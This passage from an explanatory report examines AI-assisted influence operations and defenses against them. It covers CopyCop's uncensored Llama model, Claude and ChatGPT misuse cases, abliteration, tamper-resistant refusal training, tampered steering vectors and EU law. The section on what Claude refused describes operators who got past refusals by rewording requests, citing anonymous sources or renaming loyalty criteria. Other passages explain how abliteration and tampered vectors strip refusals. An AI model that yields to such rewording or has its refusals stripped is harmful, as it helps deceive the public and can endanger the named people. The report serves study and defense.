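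In 2025, CopyCop also began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, on sites that posed as a fact-checking organization called Truefact. The Swahili site had a Swahili name, Habari Afrika, but the Turkish site kept the English name that came with its website template, "The World Times", which could have made Turkish readers suspicious.

By September 2025, only six of the 35 American sites had carried CopyCop's fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The others republished rewritten news. According to Recorded Future, this material makes the sites look established until CopyCop uses them to plant a story.

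CopyCop's planted stories fit their audiences much better. A website impersonating Armenia's Green Party accused a French nuclear company of plotting to bury waste in Dilijan National Park. A site and social media accounts posing as an independence movement in Alberta complained that the Canadian government takes the province's wealth and gives it to poorer provinces such as Quebec. Recorded Future thinks the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and sometimes Dougan prepared such stories, so CopyCop's language model may have contributed little to its best-localized material.

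### CopyCop's language model

Recorded Future is more certain that CopyCop uses a language model than about which one it uses:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded Future's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites news articles for the sites | Messages from the model left in published articles | Almost certain |
| The operators run an uncensored model themselves | A login page for a chat program on a server tied to Dougan, a script shown on French television, and Dougan's own statements | Very likely |
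| The model is one of two uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B | Dougan's mention of an uncensored Llama model, a date in a leftover message, and the popularity of the two versions | Likely |
| The GRU helped pay for the servers | Findings by the Washington Post and the US Treasury | Reported by others |

Recorded Future's identification of the model is the weakest of these claims. A leftover message from the model listed January 2023 as the end of its training data. The official date for the closest Llama model is March 2023, and models often output the wrong date. Recorded Future then picked the two most popular uncensored versions on two download sites, but popularity does not show which one CopyCop installed.

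The leftover messages also show what the operators asked for. An article about supposed Russian plans for retaliation ended with a note that "the tone is objective and factual". Text on another site mentioned apparent instructions to rewrite a text, keep all the details and return the result as JSON, a machine-readable format. A third output contained a comment that the source text seemed to mix different topics, along with a request for more context. The operators used prompting in all three cases, and their prompts were apparently quite simple.

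Recorded Future concludes that relying on uncensored models probably hampers the network, because removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. This is plausible, but the messages could have other causes. An 8-billion-parameter model is small, and unaltered models of that size may also struggle to produce a fixed format. The three messages, none of which is a refusal, reached readers because nobody deleted them, and a closed model could have added similar remarks to an article.

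At a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that no good models existed for amplifying Russian news and said that "we need to train it from the Russian perspective". He had asked TASS, a Russian state news agency, for articles he could use to fine-tune an uncensored Llama model. Recorded Future does not report that TASS agreed.

An uncensored model may write whatever Dougan requests but still describe the war as Western newspapers do unless told otherwise. Steering could in theory help, and Llama 3 8B is closely related to the model that Tam steered to the left and right. But Dougan wanted training data, which suggests he preferred fine-tuning. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had raised the question of whether propagandists would do better with purpose-built models than with generic ones. CopyCop seems to have started with a generic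 model that someone else had uncensored, though Dougan hoped for a purpose-built one.

### How operators used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine cases in which influence operations used Claude. Anthropic could see what the operators asked Claude to do, so its account shows their methods in more detail than the traces left on CopyCop's sites do. But Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, which may not be typical.

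The last column of the table uses the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and Category Six is the highest level of exposure.

| Audience | Operator | Method of localization | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Technology company in Istanbul | Census and electoral data for every constituency | Two |
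| Rural Bangladesh | One person in Bangladesh | Simple, emotional stories in Bengali | Three |
| Kenya | One marketer, probably Kenyan | Batches of 50 posts on national politics | One |
| Iran and other countries | Three Iranian state bodies | Material in six languages from invented independent voices | Three |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to an exiled opposition group | Profiles of individuals and imitation of a real activist | Two |
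| Six continents | French advertising agency | One story rewritten for different countries and political views | Two |
| Central African Republic | Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui | Broadcasts on a local radio station | Four |

The people running the Malaysian operation loaded census results and millions of voter records into a platform they built with Claude, then targeted divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and supplied a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, with real Malaysian reporting that Claude had rewritten several times. Much of the local detail came from Malaysian journalists, so the operation didn't require a model with good knowledge of the country.

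The Bangladeshi operator already had local knowledge. A program asked Claude for 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, producing at least 300 stories in total. The stories supported the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and the operator wanted them "hot and aggressive" and easy enough for villagers to understand. Other software turned them into videos for an audience with limited literacy. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian found that steering can control both reading difficulty and emotion in summaries, but written instructions were apparently enough for this operator.

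In Kenya, the operator chose the arguments and hashtags in advance and had Claude turn them into 50 posts that looked spontaneous. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same template produced advertising for shops. Steering might have made the posts slightly more varied, as it did in Veselovsky and colleagues' writing tests, but the more basic problem was that no real audience saw them.

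The three Iranian bodies produced material in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to cover 20 languages. One task was to rewrite security service bulletins as posts that seemed to come from foreign writers or independent news sources. An operator at one body described the role of Iran's cultural attachés as "not to be the narrator, but the director". At another body, dozens of activists repackaged official statements under invented identities, so both people and Claude did the localizing.

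The MEK, an exiled opposition group, went furthest in tailoring messages to individuals. Its operators collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. They also used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people.

They then had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize that an AI was involved. Of the nine cases, this one comes closest to reproducing an insider's voice. They did it by prompting, with examples of the activist's writing in the model's input. In the laboratory test described earlier, prompting was much better than steering at imitating public figures. Anthropic does not say whether the conversations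 changed anyone's mind.

The French agency's operation shows that adapting a story for a new audience takes little work. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, and used Claude to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different readers. This reuse left a trace on one day in September 2025, when several sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with only the tone adjusted for each region.

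### What Claude refused

Claude refused some requests, but the operators usually found other wording. In the Malaysian case, it identified an invented dossier about an opposition politician as material for political defamation and objected to language that suggested a psychological operation. The operator negotiated milder phrasing and kept building the platform.

In a case from the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have led security forces to act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Claude also pointed out that a scoring system for a radio station's staff rewarded political loyalty, so the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores. In a separate case involving Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to present them as confirmed.

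Anthropic describes no refusals in the Bangladeshi, Kenyan or Iranian cases. The Bangladeshi case is the most surprising, because the operator had a program called "fake_news_3.py" and acknowledged in internal notes that the stories were false. Claude may have refused some requests that Anthropic does not mention. But the accounts fit the earlier finding that models seldom refuse ordinary political writing, even when the purpose is deceptive.

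These cases probably make refusals look weaker than they are, since people who gave up after a refusal would not have been notable enough to include. Still, an uncensored model would have helped these operators mainly with accusations against particular people, because Claude did what they asked for most of their localized text.

### Local staff and borrowed reputations

The most successful operation that OpenAI has reported localized its content by employing local people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two cases, Dark Clark from Russia and Bogus Bylines from Iran. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 out of 6 for impact and the Iranian one 4. These were OpenAI's first high-impact ratings. Most earlier campaigns had received a 1 or 2.

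The Dark Clark operation aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators invented a woman called Mia Clark and presented her as the head of a research institute, the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Much of what the center published was written by researchers it recruited in the region, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

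The operators also used ChatGPT to help with internal reports about wages and hiring, and with fake leaked documents. They spread fake audio recordings as well. In one, an employee of Bolivia's state water company supposedly warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. Johnson reports that the Bolivian government denied this. The recording appeared during anti-government protests in May 2026, so its success probably depended more on timing and knowledge of Bolivian politics than on a model's writing style.

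The Iranian operation relied on the credibility of existing news outlets. It submitted articles about the US–Iran war to small and medium-sized publications under the names of at least seven invented journalists. About a dozen publications ran nearly 100 of the articles, but many drew few comments or reactions.

Another Russian operation invented an institute and used experts' names without their permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that accounts in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an Israel-based "expert community". According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, its website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute.

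The operators told ChatGPT to remove linguistic signs that they were Russian. Brandt notes that AI let them work in several languages without the mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. Despite this improvement in localization, most of the institute's posts received few views, and OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three.

Operations can also use this approach to reach officials. Anthropic linked one account to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The account's user adopted the identity of a Sudanese human rights organization and wrote testimony about the war in Sudan for two people to deliver at the United Nations. The aim was to make a government's message sound as if it came from independent local witnesses. Anthropic could not confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

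### Moving between closed and open models

Companies that run closed models can ban an operator, which gives the operator a reason to switch to an open one. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that some actors running surveillance operations had switched after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement caused them too much trouble, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. The article gives no numbers, and its one example is Mali, where the government ended up running its surveillance platform locally with other models.

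Other operators worked hard to keep using closed models. The person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Iranian operators, who cannot access Claude from Iran, used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that tried to use ChatGPT again the year after OpenAI exposed the operation, and also made videos with other companies' AI tools.

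One China-linked operation used ChatGPT to write propaganda against American data centers, even though Chinese companies publish some of the best open models. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI as saying that the operators "used American AI, rather than Chinese models", and OpenAI could not tell why. The operators may have wanted better English or found ChatGPT more convenient.

Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI can't show how many propagandists prefer closed models, because these companies mostly see people who use their own models. But some operators worked to get around bans, which suggests that they found closed models worth the effort. CopyCop is this section's main example of a network that used open-weight models instead, and a military intelligence agency reportedly helped pay for its servers.

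### Evidence of reach

Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases on the Breakout Scale, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. In several cases, Anthropic stopped the operation before it could build an audience, so the ratings understate what some operations might have achieved.

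The scale is also a poor measure of how many people an operation influenced. The Bangladeshi operation reached Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience. The operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a radio station broadcast its material every day and local news outlets carried it, but the audience may not have been persuaded.

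AI has not clearly improved the quality of propaganda. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) review evidence showing that AI has made production faster and larger in scale, whereas researchers had expected it to make influence operations more sophisticated. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) is somewhat more open to gains in quality but writes that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

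CopyCop has had more success than most. Recorded Future says that its stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four and have occasionally reached Five. Researchers at Clemson University have since measured how much they change the conversation on X. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, present Jackson's interview with two of them, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren. The team studied 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his family. For each story, they calculated:

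share = posts mentioning Zelenskyy and the story's keyword / all posts mentioning Zelenskyy

One story claimed that Zelenskyy's wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewelry, so its keyword was "Cartier". Hardly anyone had used that word in posts about Zelenskyy before. In the week after a story came out, its keyword appeared in an average of about 8% of posts about him.

This is strong evidence that the stories spread, since the keywords were so rare beforehand, but it doesn't show how many people believed them. A keyword count also includes posts that mock or debunk a story. The team chose well-documented stories, so less successful ones may be missing. Linvill argues that the network mainly wants to change what people talk about, which can affect politicians who mistake the conversation for public opinion.

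People invented CopyCop's stories, and influencers working for the network passed them to communities likely to believe them. Better-localized articles might have helped a little, but the influencers already knew how to talk to their followers. The text therefore contributed less to CopyCop's success than the size of its website network might suggest.

Propaganda operations can also reach people through chatbots. In October 2026, a Russia-linked video falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Recorded Future warns that a model could mistake CopyCop's many websites for independent sources that confirm one another. For an operation targeting chatbots this way, having many pages matters more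 than making them convincingly local, because the chatbot rewrites the claims in its own words.

### Why steering would be hard to see

Neither Recorded Future's account of CopyCop nor Anthropic's accounts of nine influence cases mention steering vectors. This is only weak evidence that propagandists don't use them. Operators can't apply steering vectors to Claude or ChatGPT, so reports about those models could not have revealed their use. CopyCop is the only operation described here with much public evidence of open-model use.

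The leftover text in CopyCop's articles shows that someone wrote prompts, but not whether that person also steered the model, because adding a steering vector would leave no text in an article. Steering might cause odd mistakes, such as repeated phrases or recipes from a neighboring country, but prompting a small model without steering can produce similar ones.

Suppose that n operations use steering and that investigators have a probability d of discovering it in each one, independently of the others. Then:

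chance that investigators discover none = (1 − d)ⁿ

If ten operations used steering and investigators had a 5% chance of detecting it in each one, they would miss all ten about 60% of the time, compared with only about 0.1% if the chance were 50%. Nobody knows the true chance, but it is probably low for a model that runs on a private server.

Outsiders usually need unusual sources to learn how a private model works. For CopyCop, these included Dougan's public statements and a script he let a television crew film. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked internal documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

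Fewer people are now looking for foreign propaganda campaigns. The US State Department has closed its Global Engagement Center, which countered them, and DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, writes that the country has dismantled its wider system for studying them. An investigator would probably need the operator's code or server to tell a steered model from a prompted one.

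## Defenses and their limits

Most technical defenses for open-weight models try to prevent users from removing the model's refusals. They do little to stop someone from steering a model toward a country's perspective or a political position, because models seldom refuse to write from those perspectives.

Developers could try to make culture and identity directions harder to use, but this would probably make the model worse for ordinary users from those cultures. The more promising defenses apply after the model has produced its output, and they target networks of fake accounts and employers' decisions.

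### Refusals that survive editing

Abliteration is easy because refusal in many models depends largely on one direction. Developers have tried to make refusals more durable before releasing the weights.

One method, extended-refusal training, changes the wording of refusals. Models usually decline with a short stock phrase. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity makes the refusal direction easy to isolate. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, a clear refusal and an ethical reason. They then fine-tuned three small models on these refusals, mixed with ordinary questions and answers. After abliteration, the original models refused 14–21% of harmful requests, while the fine-tuned ones refused 91–97%. Abliteration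 also damaged the fine-tuned models more. It lowered the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B's MMLU score by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the original, and made 11% of the fine-tuned model's answers incoherent.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes ReFAT, an adversarial training method that teaches a model to refuse even when the refusal direction has been removed from its activations. According to Young, ReFAT cut the success rate of an attack that removes this direction from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B.

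In tamper-resistant training (TAR), the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, and adjusts the weights so that the model would still refuse harmful requests afterward. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR as the first method to withstand the attacks in the paper's own tests.

Later tests were less encouraging. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, abliterated a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained with TAR. The share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers rose from 5% to 26% on one set, compared with 85% for an undefended model, and from 4% to more than 60% on another. For a third set, the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test, so TAR's protection there is unclear. These rates count a request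 as answered if any of 96 differently edited copies of the model answered it, so they overstate the success rate of a single attempt.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested ReFAT and six other defenses on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A model can seem safe because it has stopped giving useful answers at all, so they combined safety and quality in one score:

score = (1 − harm) × lowest quality rating × share of MMLU score kept

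Harm is the average over five attacks, and the quality ratings cover coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless questions. ReFAT averaged 0.391, compared with 0.469 for the undefended models, and did worse than no defense on five of the eight models. The researchers used its published settings, and tuning might have helped. Yu and colleagues designed ReFAT mainly against jailbreak prompts, not edits to the weights. Brugere and colleagues did not retest extended refusals or TAR.

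Their own method, INSEP, makes harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction that an attacker would measure. Training reduces the separation between the two groups:

separation = (difference between the group averages)² / (sum of the group variances)

Suppose the averages are 2 and 4 and each variance is 0.5, so the separation is 4. If training moves the averages to 2.9 and 3.1, the separation falls to 0.04, and an attacker who subtracts one average from the other learns almost nothing about refusal. Training also uses the model's own earlier refusals and answers to keep its behavior the same.

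INSEP averaged 0.799 and had the best average score on every model. But the researchers designed both the defense and the benchmark, and did not test fine-tuning attacks or attackers who adapt their method to the defended model.

None of these defenses stops culture or identity steering, because a steering vector for Turkish recipes or conservative comments on taxes would work whether or not the model's refusals remain intact. Durable refusals could help with requests that models normally refuse, such as requests for false accusations against a named person or abuse aimed at a religious group, but a misuser could use one of the many older models that lack this protection.

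### Removing knowledge

Kuo and colleagues conclude that safeguards remain vulnerable if they suppress answers but leave the underlying knowledge in place. A developer can instead exclude dangerous material from the training data. Abliteration can't expose knowledge the model never learned, although a user might add it later by fine-tuning.

The Chinese company Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it launched in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. General programming skill may have made up for much of the missing material. By November, Stokel-Walker reports, a Hugging Face user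 was advertising an "unrestricted" version.

Cultural knowledge is a much worse candidate for removal than instructions for breaking into computers, which have a fairly narrow use. The knowledge a model needs to pose as a Turkish person in propaganda is the same knowledge it needs to help Turkish students or write to Turkish customers. To prevent steering toward Turkey, a developer would have to remove knowledge of Turkish names, food, laws, customs and politics, since a vector computed from one of these topics can change answers about another. The model would then serve Turkish users badly, which is the problem that much of the research on culture directions is meant to fix.

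Removing only some of the material could also make stereotypes worse. A model trained on less Turkish writing would depend more on what foreigners write about Turkey. Khanuja and colleagues' features for Russia already suggest this problem.

Political and racial material raises a similar problem. A model trained without conservative arguments can't summarize a debate fairly, and one trained without racist language would struggle to help moderators find it.

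A developer could also edit the finished model with linear concept erasure, which changes the activations so that no linear probe can detect a chosen concept. Brugere and colleagues point out that this also removes the behavior that depends on the concept. Erasing "Turkish context" would therefore probably make the model worse at answering questions about Turkey.

In principle, something like INSEP could hide a culture direction while keeping the model's knowledge of that culture, though Brugere and colleagues tested it only on refusal. The developer would have to do this for every country, party and social group someone might want to imitate. A user could still type "I live in Turkey" into the prompt, and the model would have to respond to it to remain useful.

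### Screening shared steering vectors

People already share steering vectors as ready-made files. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, showed that somebody could tamper with such a vector so that it does what its label promises but also weakens refusals. Their proposed defense removes the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction. If v is the vector and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then:

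screened vector = v − (v·r)r

In the imaginary model from the first section, the Turkish vector was (3, 1). Suppose r is (−0.6, 0.8). Then v·r is −1, so the vector pushes away from refusal. Removing that component gives the screened vector, (2.4, 1.8), which no longer pushes directly against refusal but still makes the answers more Turkish. At α = 1, screening lowers the probability of "Mehmet" from 88% to 80%, still far above the 27% without steering.

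Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested the screen on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using vectors for Spanish, French, lowercase text and bold text. With tampered vectors, the models gave harmful answers to 20–55% of harmful requests. Screening recovered about 82% of the lost safety on average, calculated as:

share recovered = (tampered rate − screened rate) / (tampered rate − untampered rate)

The vectors' intended effects changed by at most 9 percentage points. Inspecting the texts used to compute the vectors was far less effective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged only 17 of 960 texts when asked to look for harmful or tampered examples.

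The same subtraction worked less well in Li and colleagues' experiments, probably because they tested ordinary vectors rather than tampered ones. Tampering works mainly by turning a vector away from refusal, so removing the component that points away from refusal undoes most of the damage. Ordinary vectors also affect safety in ways that this subtraction doesn't remove.

Screening could therefore protect a company that downloads a vector to adapt its chatbot to another country. It would not stop deliberate culture or identity steering, and anyone intent on misuse could skip it. A vector can also be harmful without weakening refusals. Li and colleagues' vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed toward refusal, so it would pass a screen that rejects only vectors pointing away from refusal. Subtracting its overlap with the refusal direction might even make it more useful to a propagandist, because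 the model would refuse fewer harmless requests.

### What model hosts can remove

Websites that host models can make misuse less convenient by removing files. Hugging Face's policy restricts "Content promoting discrimination or hate speech", as quoted in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, from ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. The policy also restricts malicious code, and clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The archive last captured the policy in October 2026, and that version dates from April 2025.

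Hugging Face's enforcement was patchy in autumn 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October it removed a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. In November, the same uploader still had other models on the site labeled "unrestricted" or "abliterated". Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left similar ones up. Removing a model's safeguards does not necessarily break the policy, since it is not the same as designing a model for attacks.

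Enforcement has been weak even where the harm is easier to see. A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

Culture vectors would be harder to police than either kind of model. A vector of 12,288 numbers takes up about 25 kilobytes at two bytes per number, and a file labeled "Turkish context" could serve a charity or a propagandist. GitHub, a software-sharing site, considers how a project is marketed when judging whether it breaks the site's rules on synthetic media. A host that did the same for vectors could remove one advertised for propaganda, but the uploader could post it again under a neutral name.

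A host can't tell from the file whether someone will use a race or gender vector to neutralize bias or to try to increase it, because the same vector can be used for both. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* acknowledges that many models can amplify discriminatory content and describes an effort to identify the riskiest ones. That approach makes sense for models with an obviously harmful purpose, but a general-purpose vector has no such purpose.

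Files removed from one site can also reappear on another. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that depict real people, users organized to copy them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users wouldn't even need to copy an ordinary steering vector, because anyone with the model and suitable examples can compute a new one in minutes.

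### Detecting and exposing networks

Social media companies can act against an influence operation without knowing how it produced its text. They can look for accounts that share devices or phone numbers, post at the same time or repeatedly promote the same websites. Making the text sound more like a Turkish voter's, for example, does not hide these signs.

Steered texts are slightly more varied, which might make posts a little harder to catch with a filter for near-duplicates, but an operator can also ask for varied wording in a prompt. Neither method would hide near-simultaneous publication, such as that on the French agency's sites.

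Platforms have more difficulty with operations that use real people instead of fake accounts. The researchers in Latin America who unknowingly worked for a Russian operation did not need to imitate local writing in their articles. To expose such an operation, someone has to trace who is paying for it.

Labeling machine-written text does little against an uncooperative user. A developer can build in a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can detect, but people who run an open model themselves can turn off the software that adds it. Labels are more useful for companies that want readers to know when they have used AI.

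Publicly exposing a network warns journalists and gives platforms accounts and websites to investigate. This helps whether a steered model, a prompted model or a person wrote the text, but exposure often comes after the material has spread. It also does not always stop an operation. Stop News, for example, returned after being exposed.

### European law

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when these techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from this ban.

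A chatbot with a hidden political slant could fall under the ban, whether its owner used steering or a prompt. A violation might be hard to prove, however, because a regulator would have to show significant harm as well as a change of opinion, and covert arguments barely changed opinions in Velez and colleagues' experiment. The ban applies less clearly to a fake local news site, because readers see articles that a person has published rather than interacting with an AI system. European regulators would also struggle to punish a network that hides its owners or operates from Moscow.

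A separate code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter lists "harmful manipulation" among the four risks that providers must always assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that companies that signed the code have met to discuss scenarios for such manipulation.

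The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the estimate below, training Llama 3.1 8B took about one-fourteenth of that, so the chapter would probably not cover the small models in most of the steering experiments.

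The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for software that screens job applicants, which it classes as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties could help an investigator find a steering vector in a hiring tool, but an amendment has delayed them until December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Investigators can already test such tools with matched applications, and European equality law already prohibits employers from discriminating by race or sex, whether or not they use AI.

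The Act also treats anyone who modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The European Commission's guidelines presume such a change if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original.

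Ordinary steering comes nowhere near this threshold. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Computing a steering vector only requires running the model on some examples, at about 2 operations per parameter per token. The table assumes 2,560 examples, as in Gurgurov and colleagues' political experiment, with 100 tokens each. For comparison, it includes fine-tuning for one pass over 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each.

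| Activity | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times as many |
| One-third threshold | 2.4 × 10²³ | Equal |
| Fine-tuning | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | One two-millionth |
| Computing one steering vector | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | One 59-millionth |

Someone would have to compute about 59 million such vectors to reach the threshold, and it is doubtful that computing them would count as training. If the compute used to train the original model is unknown, the guidelines set the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at one-third of 10²³ operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. Reaching that threshold would still take about 8 million vectors.

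The one-third figure may not be the only test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they exceed it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case assessment in which exceeding one-third creates only a presumption. On that reading, a modification below one-third could in theory make the modifier a provider if it greatly increased the model's systemic risk. The evidence on persuasion gives little reason to think that a culture vector would increase it that much.

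European hiring rules depend on what a system does, so the computing threshold does not exempt employers from them. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a screening tool can become the provider of a high-risk system even if adapting the model takes almost no computing. European law is therefore better suited to identity steering in hiring than to anonymous propaganda, although the most relevant duties do not yet apply.

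### The case for open weights

Restricting access to open weights would make steering harder, but it would also block much of the work that makes models fairer and more useful outside rich countries. Kuo and colleagues list customization, private use on one's own machines and open research among the benefits of open weights.

Research on bias needs access to a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks could measure hiring gaps in closed models such as GPT-4o, but they could neutralize race and gender directions only in open ones. Tripathy and Buckmann could not have discovered through a chat interface that a race direction can change Gemma's mortgage decisions. Access to activations also lets auditors steer a model toward honesty when they suspect someone has trained it to conceal its behavior.

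Local-language adaptation also benefits from open weights. With the weights, a university in Bangladesh can work on the large localization gap in Bengali without waiting for a foreign company. It can fine-tune the model on local texts, steer it, or test it with local readers, and keep sensitive data on its own computers. Fine-tuning is now cheap enough that access to the weights may matter more than the cost of computing. Dao-Sy and colleagues object that poorly served countries often lack access to models' internals. This objection therefore supports wider access as well as methods that don't need it.

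Uncensored models also have legitimate uses, but their value is more disputed. In the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, 何 (2026) writes that the developer of one tool for removing refusals attributes most demand to legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

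Flick's objection is strongest for uses such as cyberattacks and sexual images of real people, where an open model can add a dangerous ability or remove a refusal that matters. It is weaker for culture steering, because a propagandist can often get similar text by prompting a closed model. Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, wants a middle way that lets people customize models without removing nearly all safeguards. INSEP might help, since it aims to protect refusals without changing the rest of a model's behavior.

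New restrictions would also not affect models that people have already downloaded. Most of the steering experiments used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and copies of these would remain available to propagandists. Researchers could also keep using these models but would lose the chance to examine and adapt newer ones.
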